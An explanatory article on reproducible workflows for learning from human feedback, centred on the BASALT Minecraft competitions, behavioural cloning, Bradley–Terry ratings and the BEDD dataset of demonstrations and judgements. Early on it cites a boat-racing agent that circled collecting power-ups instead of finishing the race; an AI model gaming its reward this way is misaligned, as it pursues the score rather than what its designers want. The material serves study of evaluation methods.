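# Reproducible workflows for learning from human feedback, from training on demonstrations to ranking agents by shared comparisons

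## The parts of a workflow from demonstrations to a leaderboard

Methods for learning from human feedback train an AI agent from what people show or judge, instead of from a reward function that a programmer writes by hand. An agent is any program that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a character in a video game, a robot arm or a chatbot. Most research groups publish only a method and a table of results. A few also release the recordings of people doing the task, the training code, the recorded attempts of earlier agents and people's judgments of those attempts. An outsider can then train a new agent and see where it ranks among the old ones. The fullest release of this kind comes from BASALT, a set of Minecraft tasks that began as a competition in 2021.

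### Tasks that nobody can score with a formula

Ordinary reinforcement learning depends on a reward function, a formula that turns each step of an agent's behaviour into a number. The agent learns to make the total as large as it can. In Go, the rules supply the formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, and it is far from clear how. If a programmer rewarded heat in the pan and movement of the fork, the robot might learn to stir an empty pan.

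Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) give a real example of this kind of failure in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*. An agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle forever collecting power-ups, which raised its score, and never finished the race. The researchers attribute the failure to training that treats the reward formula as a complete statement of what the designer wants, when it is at best evidence of it.

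Without a formula, people can still do the task themselves, and they can watch two attempts and pick the better one. A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, including what they saw and did at each step. A pairwise comparison is a judgement that one of two attempts at the same task is better, or that the two are equal. Whoever makes the comparison is called the judge.

Demonstrations suit training because each one holds hundreds or thousands of actions to copy. They work poorly for evaluation because a good agent may build a good house that looks like nobody else's. Each comparison carries far less information, but a judge can compare any attempts, even at a task the judge could not do. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than numerical scores. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, add that it is hard to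 score an agent that has done half the task, and harder to keep that score consistent with everyone else's.

Comparisons can also train an agent. Researchers first use them to train a reward model, a network that scores behaviour, and its scores then replace the missing reward function. "Human comparisons" in a paper may therefore refer to data for training, data for evaluation, or both. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors compared clips of one to two seconds and typically answered in three to five seconds. Between 30 minutes and five hours of human time was enough for each experiment.

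### From recordings to judged attempts

The workflow runs from demonstrations through training code, a trained agent, rollouts, judgements and ratings to a leaderboard. Each step uses what the previous one produced. If two groups differ at a single step, a gap between their final scores may come from that difference rather than from their methods.

A workflow should specify which demonstrations it trains on. Milani and colleagues released the BASALT recordings uncleaned, with a list of the odd ones. The list includes 67 recordings of the cave-finding task in which the player kept exploring after finding a cave, though the instructions were to stop. Two groups could both report training on "the BASALT demonstrations" even if only one of them had deleted those files.

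The training code turns recordings into an agent. The simplest method is behavioural cloning: supervised training of an agent to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the agent, with adjustable parameters θ, gives to action a after observation s. Training looks for the parameters that minimise

L(θ) = −E[log π(a | s)],

where the average E runs over all the observation–action pairs in the demonstrations. The loss at one step is thus the negative log-probability of the demonstrated action. If the agent gave that action a probability of 0.5, the step costs 0.69; at 0.01 it costs 4.6.

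This formula doesn't measure whether the task succeeded, and its average weights every step equally. In BASALT's waterfall task, for example, the player has to pour out a bucket of water on a mountainside and take a picture of the result. Shah and colleagues trained a behavioural-cloning agent that learned to walk up to waterfalls but seldom made one. They presume this is because "place water" is such a tiny share of the recorded actions. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. In the dataset that Milani and colleagues describe, a waterfall demonstration lasts 84 seconds on average, at 20 actions a second, or 1,680 actions. If pouring takes one of them, and the agent gives it a probability of 1 in 1,680 at the right moment, the loss on that step is 7.4, but it adds only 0.004 to the average.

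Behavioural cloning also assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) makes explicit. The agent copies the demonstrator's mistakes and pauses too, so whether the training code drops "no-op" steps, at which the player does nothing, can matter a good deal. Milani and colleagues drop them. The loss also varies between papers that use the same name for the method. *Ratatouille* (2025), a study of robots that move among pedestrians, gives the log-probability loss for discrete actions and the squared difference between predicted and demonstrated actions for continuous ones.

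For the trained agent, the important details are what it may observe and do. Milani and colleagues note that several groups had claimed to solve an older Minecraft task, obtaining a diamond. Often their agents could read the full state of the game while others saw only pixels, or used a hand-trimmed set of actions, or played in a simplified version of the world. Success on these easier problems is little evidence that an agent can solve the original one.

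A rollout is one recorded attempt by an agent at a task. A seed is a number that fixes the starting world or the random draws so that a run can be repeated. In Minecraft, the nearest cave may be a few steps from the starting point with one seed and far away with another. BASALT therefore uses a fixed list of test seeds, kept separate from training, and its judges only compare two attempts from the same seed.

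Judgements depend on who gives them and what question they answer. The BASALT judges had to pass a Minecraft quiz to take part. They then said which player did better overall and, separately, which seemed more human-like. An agent can win on one question and lose on the other, so readers need to know which one the judges answered, and a paper that reports only "human preference" leaves that out.

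### From judgements to a ranking

A rating is a number estimated for each agent from many pairwise comparisons. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB))).

According to *CoArena* (2026), the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had developed the same model earlier for chess tournaments. Fitting it means finding the ratings that make the recorded judgements most probable. Suppose A's rating is 0.7 above B's, and B's is 1.1 above C's. Then A should beat B in 67% of comparisons, and B should beat C in 75%. The gap between A and C must be 1.8, so A should beat C in 86%, even if no judge has compared the two. Christiano and colleagues train their reward model with the same formula, replacing an agent's rating with the summed reward of a clip. They also allow for a judge who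 answers at random 10% of the time.

The 86% depends on the assumption that quality lies on a single scale. Such a scale cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, because sA would have to exceed sB, sB exceed sC, and sC exceed sA. Cycles can occur when judges care about several things at once, such as speed, tidiness and safety.

The fitting program still returns ratings. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that these ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The ranking can therefore depend on how often each pair is compared. Suppose each winner in the cycle above leads by the same margin. If judges see all three pairings equally often, the three agents get equal ratings.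 If the organisers run the A–B pairing far more often than the others, A ranks first, and if they run B–C far more often, B ranks first.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the assumption on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings implied. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for it hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. At least on that site, then, the ranking is more reliable than the odds a reader might compute from the ratings, and those odds are wrong for the comparison a developer most wants, between the new version and the old.

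Ties need a rule as well, because the basic model covers only wins and losses. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), which ranks AI systems that write browser games, counts a tie as half a win for each side, and does the same when the voter finds both games bad. Other methods add a separate parameter for ties. The choice can change a rating a lot. If A wins 50 of 100 comparisons with B, loses 10 and ties 40, dropping the ties gives A 83% of the wins and a rating gap of 1.6. Counting each tie as half a win lowers A's share to 70% and the gap to 0.85.

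A leaderboard is a published ranking of agents by rating or score. The rating formula uses only differences, so the same constant can be added to every rating, and the zero point has to be set by convention. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena fixes one model at 1,114. *RSI Arena* (2026) sets the average of its own models at 1,000, on a scale where a model rated 100 points above another is expected to win 64% of the votes when their answers are similar in style. A score of 1,114 on one site therefore can't be compared with a score of 1,114 on the other. Shah and colleagues planned to rescale the scores in each BASALT task to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Under that scheme, an agent's published score falls when stronger agents join the pool, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

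### Doing it again, and adding to it

Reproducing a result means obtaining it again with the original data and code, while replicating it means obtaining the same finding with a new implementation or new data. These meanings follow the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) and ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). ACM, the main society for computing research, had until then used the two words the other way round. Older papers may therefore use them that way too, as do some newer ones. Shah and colleagues, for example, write "replicability" for recreating the scores exactly.

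Anyone who runs the rating script on stored judgements should reproduce the published numbers almost to the last digit. With Elo, the chess system that updates ratings after each game, they also need the comparisons in their original order, because the order affects the result (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025, *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*). New judges who watch the same videos can replicate the ranking only approximately, because they will disagree with the first judges on some pairs.

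Reusing stored recordings and judgements saves the most where human labour is expensive. The BASALT evaluation of 2022 took 3,049 comparisons and 273 hours of judges' time, and cost $14,849, or just under $5 a comparison. It covered 17 agents, which form 136 possible pairs. Adding an eighteenth agent creates 17 more pairs, whereas a group starting from nothing would face all 153. This saving requires both the old recordings, so that judges can compare the new agent's attempts with them, and the old judgements, so that nobody has to rank the other 17 agents again.

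The new comparisons must also connect the new agent to the others. *CoArena* cites Ford's condition that best-fitting Bradley–Terry ratings exist only if a chain of wins and a chain of losses connect every agent to every other. An agent that loses all its matches breaks this condition, because lowering its rating always improves the fit. Giving it a finite rating requires an extra assumption, and TrueSkill, the Bayesian method that BASALT uses, has one built in.

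All this assumes that old and new judgements can be pooled, but judges' standards may change even though the recordings do not. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) follows votes on "frozen" pairs, chatbots that did not change from one vote to the next, and finds that the verdicts drift as voters' standards rise. If voters become stricter with all agents equally, the winner of a pair may stay the same, but the ratings can still change because of how ties are counted. Suppose that a new agent wins three quarters of the comparisons that have a winner, and that ties and "both bad" verdicts count as half a win for each agent. If ties and "both bad" verdicts together make up one verdict in ten, the new agent's rating is 0.97 above its opponent's. If stricter judges raise that share to four in ten, the gap shrinks to 0.62.

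The same study tests one remedy. For each frozen model, the researchers estimate the monthly shift in "both are bad" votes from pairs that do not involve that model, then subtract it from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. If a trend remains, the drift was not common to all the models, and a single correction cannot remove it. A small benchmark has no such stream of votes, but its organizers can ask new judges to redo some old comparisons. Redoing a hundred would cost about $490 at BASALT's prices and would be enough to detect a large shift in standards, but not a small one.

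## How the BASALT competitions retrained and judged their entries

BASALT was a competition held in 2021 and 2022 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The organisers gave each team four Minecraft tasks described in English, recordings of people doing them, and a behavioural-cloning agent as a starting point. Teams submitted their trained agents and training code, and judges compared videos of the agents in pairs.

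### The four tasks

Rohin Shah, who led the 2021 contest, explained the choice of tasks in his *Alignment Newsletter*. If a program could grade the agents, an entrant could use it as a reward function, so the organisers looked for tasks that only people could grade. When a reader objected that a program could still check parts of a task, Shah agreed that this was possible in Minecraft. The organisers had considered tasks graded from the game's internal state, which entrants are not allowed to use, but they liked those tasks less.

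In the cave task, the agent starts on a plain and has three minutes to find a cave. It may not dig down from the surface, and it must end the attempt itself once inside. Of the four tasks, this one comes closest to having a formula for success, but a programmer would still have to decide how far a hollow must extend to count as a cave.

In the waterfall task, the agent is on a mountainside with a water bucket and has five minutes to build "a beautiful waterfall" and then move to a spot with a scenic view of it. The last view before the agent ends the attempt counts as its photograph. A program could detect falling water but couldn't judge the quality of the picture. It would also have to distinguish the agent's waterfall from the natural ones in the mountains. AIcrowd, the company that hosted both contests, warned entrants on its 2021 page that an agent without memory can't easily tell them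 apart.

The animal pen is also a five-minute task, and some of its conditions are easy to check. The pen needs a gate and at least two animals of the same kind, and it must stand next to a village house. The agent must also not harm the village, for example by taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, or attacking villagers. The instructions give these acts only as examples, so a formula that penalised only them would miss other kinds of damage.

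The last task is to build a house in the style of the village within 12 minutes, again without doing harm, and then turn around slowly to show it. The organisers said they preferred slight deviations to an exact copy of a neighbouring house. Similarity to the neighbouring houses, the obvious scoring formula, therefore doesn't work, because an exact copy would get the highest score.

### What the organisers retrained

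The 2022 rules, published as AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022*, required every submission to include its training code. The organisers ranked the submitted agents and then retrained only those in line for a prize. They deleted every file over 30 MB from the submission and ran the training code for a total of up to four days across all four tasks. According to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), the machine had 12 processor cores, 56 GB of memory and one Nvidia K80 graphics card. It already held the demonstrations and VPT, a set of models that OpenAI had pretrained to play Minecraft, so neither counted towards a team's 30 MB upload limit.

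If a training program required human feedback while it ran, contractors connected to the machine remotely and provided up to ten hours of it, following instructions of at most ten pages. Time spent waiting for a contractor did not count against the four-day limit.

Without the file limit, a team could submit "training code" that merely loads a finished model. In their proposal for the 2021 contest, Shah and colleagues intended the other limits to keep retraining affordable, give small teams a chance, and reward efficient use of human feedback.

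If a retrained agent performs about as well as the submitted one, the team's code can produce an agent of that quality within the limits. Retraining can therefore catch a team that trained its agent with far too much computing power, or with information taken from inside the simulator, then handed in code that followed the rules and claimed the agent came from it. Under the rules, a team could be disqualified if the retrained agent was significantly worse and the team had no good explanation.

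The check is much weaker as a test of reproducibility. The rules set no threshold for "significantly worse", so the organisers decided what it meant. The published scores are for the submitted agents, so nobody knows how the judges would have scored the retrained ones. One retraining run gives little evidence of how much the result varies from run to run, and the organisers did not retrain agents from teams outside the prizes. Finally, the ten-hour limit applied only to feedback given during training. A team could spend weeks labelling images beforehand and upload the labels, provided the files were small enough.

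An older Minecraft contest had a stricter procedure. In its second round, according to AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2020*, the organisers trained each team's code for four days on private data and based the final standings on the resulting agents. A reward function scored those agents. For BASALT, the same procedure would have required up to 52 days of machine time and 130 hours of live feedback for the 13 teams in the published comparisons of 2022, before judges could start comparing videos.

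The 2021 contest had the same limits of four days, ten hours and 30 MB. In *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report that the retrained agents behaved much like the submitted ones and that nobody was disqualified. None of the top teams had used live human feedback, so the organisers did not have to test whether an agent comes out the same when different people give the feedback.

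### Judging and scores

In 2021, anyone could compare videos on the contest website while submissions were open. There were too few of these votes for a reliable ranking, and the final leaderboard had a completely different order. For the final scores, the organisers used paid contractors and barred entrants from judging.

The 2022 organisers dropped the public vote. While submissions were open, they watched one recording per task and graded it from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a random agent and 5 a human. These grades did not count towards the final result, which was based on comparisons by 65 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The organisers planned to rate up to 50 teams and give the best 20 a longer second round.

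The contest also changed between 2021 and 2022. In 2021, entrants received 40 to 80 demonstrations per task, and crafting was simplified. In 2022, they received thousands of recordings and the pretrained VPT models, and agents had to craft items by moving a mouse through the game's menus, as people do. Milani and colleagues note that all the 2022 agents could find their way around the world. They differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently.

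The number of teams rose from 37 to 63, and the number of submissions from 271 to 504. The organisers credit part of the growth to a new beginners' track. They also report that 11 teams beat the baselines, up from 10 the year before, and infer that the additional teams were mostly less experienced. However, only eight of the 11 teams in the score table have a higher average than the supplied baseline.

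The scores below come from the 2022 table. Zero is roughly the average agent on each task, and higher is better.

| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
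| Supplied baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS (9th) | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt (11th) | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random agent | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The text of the same report gives GoUp's overall score as 2.09. This must be an error, since GoUp's four task scores average 0.73 and add up to 2.91.

GoUp won clearly, but it was further from the weaker human (1.44) than from the baseline (1.05). Its lead over the other teams came mostly from waterfalls and houses. The sponsors had offered $100,000 for human-level play on three of the four tasks. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* (2022) defined human-level play as judges preferring the agent to human demonstrations at least half the time. No agent matched the human players. Both players had co-written the *BEDD* paper and probably knew better than most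 what the judges would look for.

The judges' answers to more detailed questions explain some of the gap. In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues report that GoUp's agent made waterfalls at a rate close to the humans' but did much worse at choosing a good location and taking a good picture. Counting waterfalls alone would therefore have put GoUp almost level with the humans, whereas the judges put it 0.73 behind the weaker human on this task.

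### How GoUp, UniTeam and KAIROS built their agents

GoUp noticed that all four tasks follow the same course: the agent walks around, looks for a target and then does something there. For the walking, the team used a VPT model that it had trained further on the cave recordings. To find the targets, it trained image recognisers on frames that team members had labelled by hand: 10,000 of caves and holes, 4,000 of animals, 10,000 for telling flat ground from uneven ground, and 1,750 for recognising mountain tops. A hand-written controller switched between these components.

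The building was largely scripted. Once the recogniser detected flat ground, a script had the agent take a few actions and used the changes in the game image to check that the ground was flat. If it wasn't, the agent dug or filled in blocks, and moved on if that failed. Fixed sequences of actions then put up the pillars, walls and doors of the house. The script detected straight lines in the image to keep the agent facing the right way.

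UniTeam searched the demonstrations instead of training a new agent on them. VPT turns a stretch of gameplay into a list of numbers, so that similar situations get similar lists. The agent looked for the recorded situation closest to its own and began to copy what the human player had done next. It measured closeness by adding up the absolute differences between the two lists. The agent's situation diverges from the recorded one over time, so it searched again when the difference passed a fixed threshold or after 128 steps (6.4 seconds of play). UniTeam did better than any other entry at finding caves, but only slightly better than the baseline on waterfalls.

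KAIROS, unlike the two leaders, trained its agent on people's comparisons. While the agent was learning, a person watched pairs of its attempts and said which was better. A reward model attached to VPT learned from these judgements, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The team then trained the agent to imitate the demonstrations and earn a high score from the reward model at the same time. For imitation, they used IQ-Learn, which estimates each action's long-term value from demonstrations. Further penalties discouraged the agent from straying from the demonstrators' actions or changing too much between rounds of training.

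### Why the judges called fewer draws

Draws provide little information about which agent is better, so an evaluation with a high draw rate needs more comparisons. Milani and colleagues report a draw rate of 80% for 2021, though the retrospective they cite for it does not include that figure. In 2022 the rate was 28% for caves, 31% for waterfalls, and 44% each for animal pens and houses. The organisers collected extra comparisons for animal pens and houses to compensate for the draws.

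They take the drop as a sign that the new set-up works, but caution that it may be due to the switch from contractors to Mechanical Turk workers. Filtering may also have contributed. The 2022 organisers threw out 417 low-quality answers, including those of workers who gave the same answer every time, so anyone who always clicked "draw" would have been removed.

The 2022 pool also contained two humans and a random agent, none of which appear in the 2021 table. Matches involving any of these three should be lopsided and rarely end in a draw, and they make up 45 of the 136 possible pairs. The overall draw rate was 37%. If judges saw every pair equally often and never called a draw in those 45, the rate among the remaining agents would have been 56%, still well below 80%. The make-up of the pool therefore probably explains only part of the drop.

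### The contest's aim and its ranking

BASALT was meant to promote research on learning from human feedback, but the rules let teams use any method, including hand-written scripts. The only firm restriction was that teams could not extract extra information from the simulator. Shah and colleagues argued in the proposal that people building AI systems in the real world aren't restricted in their methods either. They expected that good performance would require learning from feedback anyway, because the tasks were so hard to specify. They also hoped that having to do well on four tasks would discourage teams from hand-coding a solution to each.

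In 2021 the organisers received hardly any questions about the rules, because any way of solving the tasks counted as progress. The sister contest, which was about obtaining diamonds, banned many methods, so its organisers had to keep explaining what was allowed and checking that teams had complied.

The expectation about feedback did not hold up well. The tasks were public and did not change, so a team could study them and write code for each. KAIROS did this in 2021 and won with a hand-designed controller, a recogniser trained on about 82,000 labelled images, and several scripted behaviours. In the cave task, a script ended the attempt once the recogniser gave a high probability that the agent was in a cave. Judges also rated that agent the most human-like. In 2022 KAIROS, with largely the same members, followed the contest's aim much more closely and came ninth.

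GoUp learned a good deal from people, so its entry doesn't show that scripts beat learning from feedback. Shah and colleagues define feedback as any information about what the designer wants, which includes GoUp's 25,750 labelled images and the demonstrations behind its walking model. GoUp didn't use people's judgements of its agent's behaviour, the kind of feedback needed for a task nobody can demonstrate.

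The low score of KAIROS doesn't show that comparisons are a poor way to train an agent, because the table has no version of the agent trained without them. Its average was also only 0.04 below the baseline's. In 2021, first and third place were 0.12 apart, and Shah and colleagues thought that a second evaluation might well have changed the order of the top three.

The third-placed team of 2021, NotYourRL, tried training a reward model on comparisons between clips. It ran out of time to collect human judgments, so it generated the comparisons by rule, preferring human clips to the agent's, the agent's to random ones, and later clips to earlier ones. The reward model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy on every task, but training an agent on it brought no visible improvement, and the team submitted an agent trained by imitation alone. One possible reason for the lack of improvement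 is that the model had learned to tell a human from a bot without learning much about the task.

In 2022 the organisers responded to the conflict by leaving the ranking alone and awarding separate prize money for research. Five advisers each read about the methods, watched the agents and gave $1,000 to one team. They could look at the scores but tended to favour elegant and ambitious ideas over high placings. UniTeam and KABasalt received two votes each, KAIROS received one, and the winner, GoUp, received none.

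Milani and colleagues recommend that future contests supply a more varied set of working baselines. The baseline supplied for the main tasks in 2022 used behavioural cloning, and voggite took third place by refining it. The KABasalt team wanted to train a reward model on people's preferences but first had to make VPT work with existing reinforcement-learning software, and this integration became its main contribution.

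## The BASALT benchmark package of data, training code and judging tools

In 2023, the organisers published the materials from the 2022 contest as a benchmark that researchers can use at any time, called the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset (BEDD). It contains the recordings of people doing the four tasks, the judges' comparisons and the videos they watched, and code for training a new agent and having people judge it.

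### The demonstrations

The recordings fill 13,928 video files. Twenty times a second, the recording software saved an image of 640 by 360 pixels along with the player's keyboard and mouse input, which makes 26 million image–action pairs. Milani and colleagues give these figures for each task:

| Task | Video files | Attempts | Hours | Size (GB) | Average length | Ended by the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
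| Cave | 5,466 | 5,466 | 91 | 165 | 60 s | 93% |
| Waterfall | 4,230 | 4,176 | 97 | 175 | 84 s | 98% |
| Animal pen | 2,833 | 2,708 | 89 | 165 | 119 s | 95% |
| House | 1,399 | 778 | 85 | 146 | 391 s | 92% |
| Total | 13,928 | 13,128 | 361 | 651 | 99 s | 95% |

The tasks have about the same number of hours of demonstrations but very different numbers of attempts. There are 5,466 searches for a cave but only 778 houses, and the houses have to match several styles of village.

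Milani and colleagues call the last column the success rate. They count an attempt as a success if the player ended it, whether or not the player did the task, and as a failure if the player died or ran out of time.

Twenty contractors from the freelancing site Upwork recorded attempts between April and July 2022 for $20 an hour, and three of the organisers added some of their own. The contractors had already recorded other Minecraft data and knew the software, a modified version of the game. Its source code is not public, so outsiders who reuse the recordings can't easily make more in exactly the same way.

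Milani and colleagues' report on the contest gives the length of the demonstrations as "over 600h", which is almost certainly a slip for gigabytes. At 20 images a second, 26 million images last 361 hours. The file sizes give a similar figure, since most of the videos take up about 4 megabits a second, or 1.8 GB an hour, so 651 GB holds about 360 hours. The instructions for the VPT code, OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), put the BASALT data at around 150 GB per task, or 600 GB in all. The organisers budgeted $10,000 for contractors, enough for only 500 hours of play.

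### Faults in the recordings

The organisers did not clean the recordings, but they searched them for faults and published what they found.

The recorder starts a new file every five minutes, so one attempt may span several files. A house that took 12 minutes to build is split across three. Treating each house-building file as a separate attempt overcounts the attempts by 621, and most of the extra ones start with the work partly done.

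The organisers join two files if they share an identifier, the first is exactly five minutes long, and the player never pressed escape in it while all menus were closed. A shared identifier isn't enough because different attempts sometimes have the same one. Pressing escape ends an attempt but also closes the inventory, so the rule only counts presses made while all menus were closed. After looking at the first frames of all the videos, the organisers estimated that this method has an error rate under 1%. The release includes the resulting list of attempts.

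Simple behavioural cloning hardly needs these boundaries because it treats each frame separately. They matter more for methods that learn from a whole attempt, which can pick up, for example, that a player who has finished a house turns around to show it.

Some recordings also have flaws. The file names of the 67 cave recordings where the player kept exploring all begin with the same three words, so one person probably misread the instructions. Another player ended an attempt after less than two seconds, probably by a misclick, and another made stone tools instead of looking for a cave. One recording has over three minutes of video, but its action file covers only 20 seconds. In several waterfall recordings, the player finishes the waterfall and then stares at it for three minutes until time runs out.

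The success rate is unreliable because it counts the misclick as a success and the 67 recordings in which the player found a cave as failures.

Milani and colleagues estimate that such oddities make up less than 1% of the attempts and doubt that they affect training. However, the researchers found them by sorting the attempts on various measures and looking at the extremes, so they would have missed a player who built an ugly house in an ordinary amount of time.

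The videos also differ in how the recorder compressed them. About 88% use one version of the H.264 format, and most of the rest use another, probably because the players' computers differed. A neural network might detect the difference even though people can't see it. If players with one kind of computer happened to build in a particular style, an agent could learn to associate traces of the compression with that style. This association would be useless in the live game, where the agent's images aren't compressed as video.

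OpenAI stripped the action files of any information that the contest rules did not allow, and promised to upload the unmodified files after the contest. The promise was still in the instructions in November 2024. The action files for some of OpenAI's other Minecraft recordings include the player's position and inventory. A researcher could use the inventory to find the exact moment when a player emptied the water bucket.

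### Training an agent with the supplied example

The release includes example code that trains an agent by behavioural cloning on top of VPT, a model OpenAI trained on Minecraft videos from the internet. These videos show the screen but not which keys the player pressed, so OpenAI first trained a model to infer players' actions from video, using contractors' recordings in which the keys are known. OpenAI then used this model to label the internet videos and trained VPT to imitate the labelled actions. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes this method as semi-supervised imitation learning.

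VPT's size makes it hard to retrain for a new task. OpenAI published a script that retrains it on an ordinary graphics card, but the script processes one sample at a time, and OpenAI describes it as a rough demonstration. The BEDD example uses VPT only to turn each frame into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what the frame shows. A separate network then learns to predict the player's action from the embedding, while VPT stays unchanged. The training uses the standard behavioural cloning loss, with the embedding in place of the observation.

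The organisers say that a successful entry in the 2022 contest inspired this approach, and they cite the code of voggite, which came third. That team computed the embeddings of all the demonstrations in advance, which means VPT processes each frame only once, however often the small network trains on it. The training code uses *imitation*, an open-source library of imitation-learning methods, which KABasalt had connected to VPT during the contest.

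voggite also gave rare actions more weight in training. This addresses the problem that pouring out the water is such a tiny part of a waterfall demonstration. Milani and colleagues mention no such weighting in their description of the example.

Before training, the example deletes every step where the player did nothing, because OpenAI's results with VPT had suggested that this helps. An agent trained with those steps can get stuck standing still, because each frame then looks much like the last and the network gives standing still a similar probability again. If that probability is 0.9, the agent takes ten steps on average to move again, or half a second, but at 0.999 it takes 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds of a three-minute search for a cave.

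The deletion also removes most of the damage done by players who stared at their waterfalls. Three minutes of staring is 3,600 steps, more than twice the length of an average waterfall demonstration. But the agent can no longer learn when to wait, for example for a cow to follow it into the pen.

The trained agent then plays the four tasks on fixed test seeds, and the program saves the videos for the judges. Milani and colleagues list 11 seeds per task, which makes 44 videos at one attempt per seed, but they mention only 10 seeds in the contest report. Judges can only compare a new attempt with an old one from the same seed, so users should check that the stored recordings cover all 11. One animal-pen seed has seven digits, which may be a typing error, since the other 43 seeds have five.

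Judges cost money, so it is worth checking first that the agent does anything sensible. Milani and colleagues suggest counting right mouse clicks, which place blocks. People make about 180 of them when building a house, so an agent that makes none can't have built one. The researchers warn against training an agent to raise such counts, since it could do so by clicking at random. Unlike the other four tasks, the benchmark's fifth task, crafting a diamond shovel, has a reward function, so researchers can use it to test an algorithm without judges.

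The paper gives no rating for the new example, so users have no published rating to compare their agent with. The judges had rated the contest's baseline, but that baseline retrained VPT itself. Results may also depend on the version of PyTorch, a machine learning library. OpenAI's VPT code requires version 1.9.0, which doesn't work with Python 3.10 or later, and OpenAI warns that a newer version might subtly change the models' behavior and lower their performance below the reported level.

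### The judging site and form

The organisers also released the code for the judging site, a web page with a simple Python server behind it. A researcher adds videos of a new agent and sends judges the site's address. In the contest, the site first picked one of the four tasks at random. It then chose the two agents whose comparison would most reduce the uncertainty in the ratings, and showed their attempts from the same seed side by side.

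Above the videos, the judge sees the task description and can open examples of good attempts. On the waterfall form, the questions are in substance:

1. Did the player make a waterfall?
2. Did the video end with the player looking at a waterfall that the player had built?
3. Who moved more efficiently?
4. Who picked the better location for the waterfall?
5. Who took the better picture of it?
6. Who seemed more like a human and less like a bot?
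7. Who was better overall?

The judge answers questions 1 and 2 for each player separately. For questions 3 to 6, the options are the left player, the right player, a draw and "not applicable". Question 7 is compulsory and has no "not applicable" option. The judge must justify the overall verdict in at least 100 characters.

This form wrongly told judges that players take the picture by throwing a snowball, which seems to be left over from an earlier version of the task. In 2022, players took the picture by ending the attempt, and they started without snowballs. A judge waiting for a snowball may have concluded that neither player had taken a picture, and the form said to choose "draw" in that case. Question 2 fits the 2022 rules because it asks about the end of the video. Anyone who reuses the form should correct the description first.

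The forms for the other tasks are longer, with nine questions each for the cave and house tasks and 11 for the animal-pen task, including the overall verdict. Judges completed 722 cave forms, 682 waterfall forms, 914 animal-pen forms and 731 house forms. Multiplying each task's forms by its number of questions and adding the results gives the 27,905 "comparison points" that Milani and colleagues report. These points come from only 3,049 pairs of videos, and a judge's answers about the same pair are not independent.

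### The judges

The organisers only accepted Mechanical Turk workers who had completed at least 10,000 jobs on the site, with 99% of their work accepted. These workers then took a multiple-choice quiz about Minecraft, with questions such as what a bed is for, which creatures can hurt the player, and which blocks can be collected by hand. To pass, a worker had to correctly tick or leave blank at least 65% of the boxes. More than half of the options were correct, so ticking every box would have brought a worker fairly close to the pass mark. The quiz tested whether workers had played the game, but not whether they could tell if a house matched the style of a village.

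The organisers paid $3.75 per form, expecting each to take 15 minutes, or $15 an hour. Workers took just over five minutes on average, so they earned nearly $44 an hour. Paying per form meant that workers who hurried earned more per hour.

The times suggest that some judges did hurry. Judges spent an average of 375 seconds on a house comparison, including the nine questions and the written reason. A human demonstration of this task lasts 391 seconds on average, and an agent that never ends its attempt runs for 12 minutes. Unless most of the agents stopped early, many judges must have skipped through the videos or played them faster. A judge who skips can still see whether a house is there at the end, but may miss that the agent damaged a farm along the way.

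The organisers looked for careless answers by checking the written reasons for duplicates and irrelevant text. They rejected 417 answers, 12% of the total. Milani and colleagues found the written reasons very helpful for this and recommend asking for them in future contests.

The released file contains all the responses, with a separate list of the workers whose answers the organisers rejected. Users have to remove these answers before calculating ratings, or they won't get the published numbers.

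About ten of the 65 workers completed more than 100 forms each, so they supplied at least a third of the data. The busiest worker supplied about 10%. Milani and colleagues consider this a healthy spread, but it means that about ten people's preferences have a large influence on the ranking. The organisers did not record the workers' age, background or skill at Minecraft, which would have helped to interpret those preferences.

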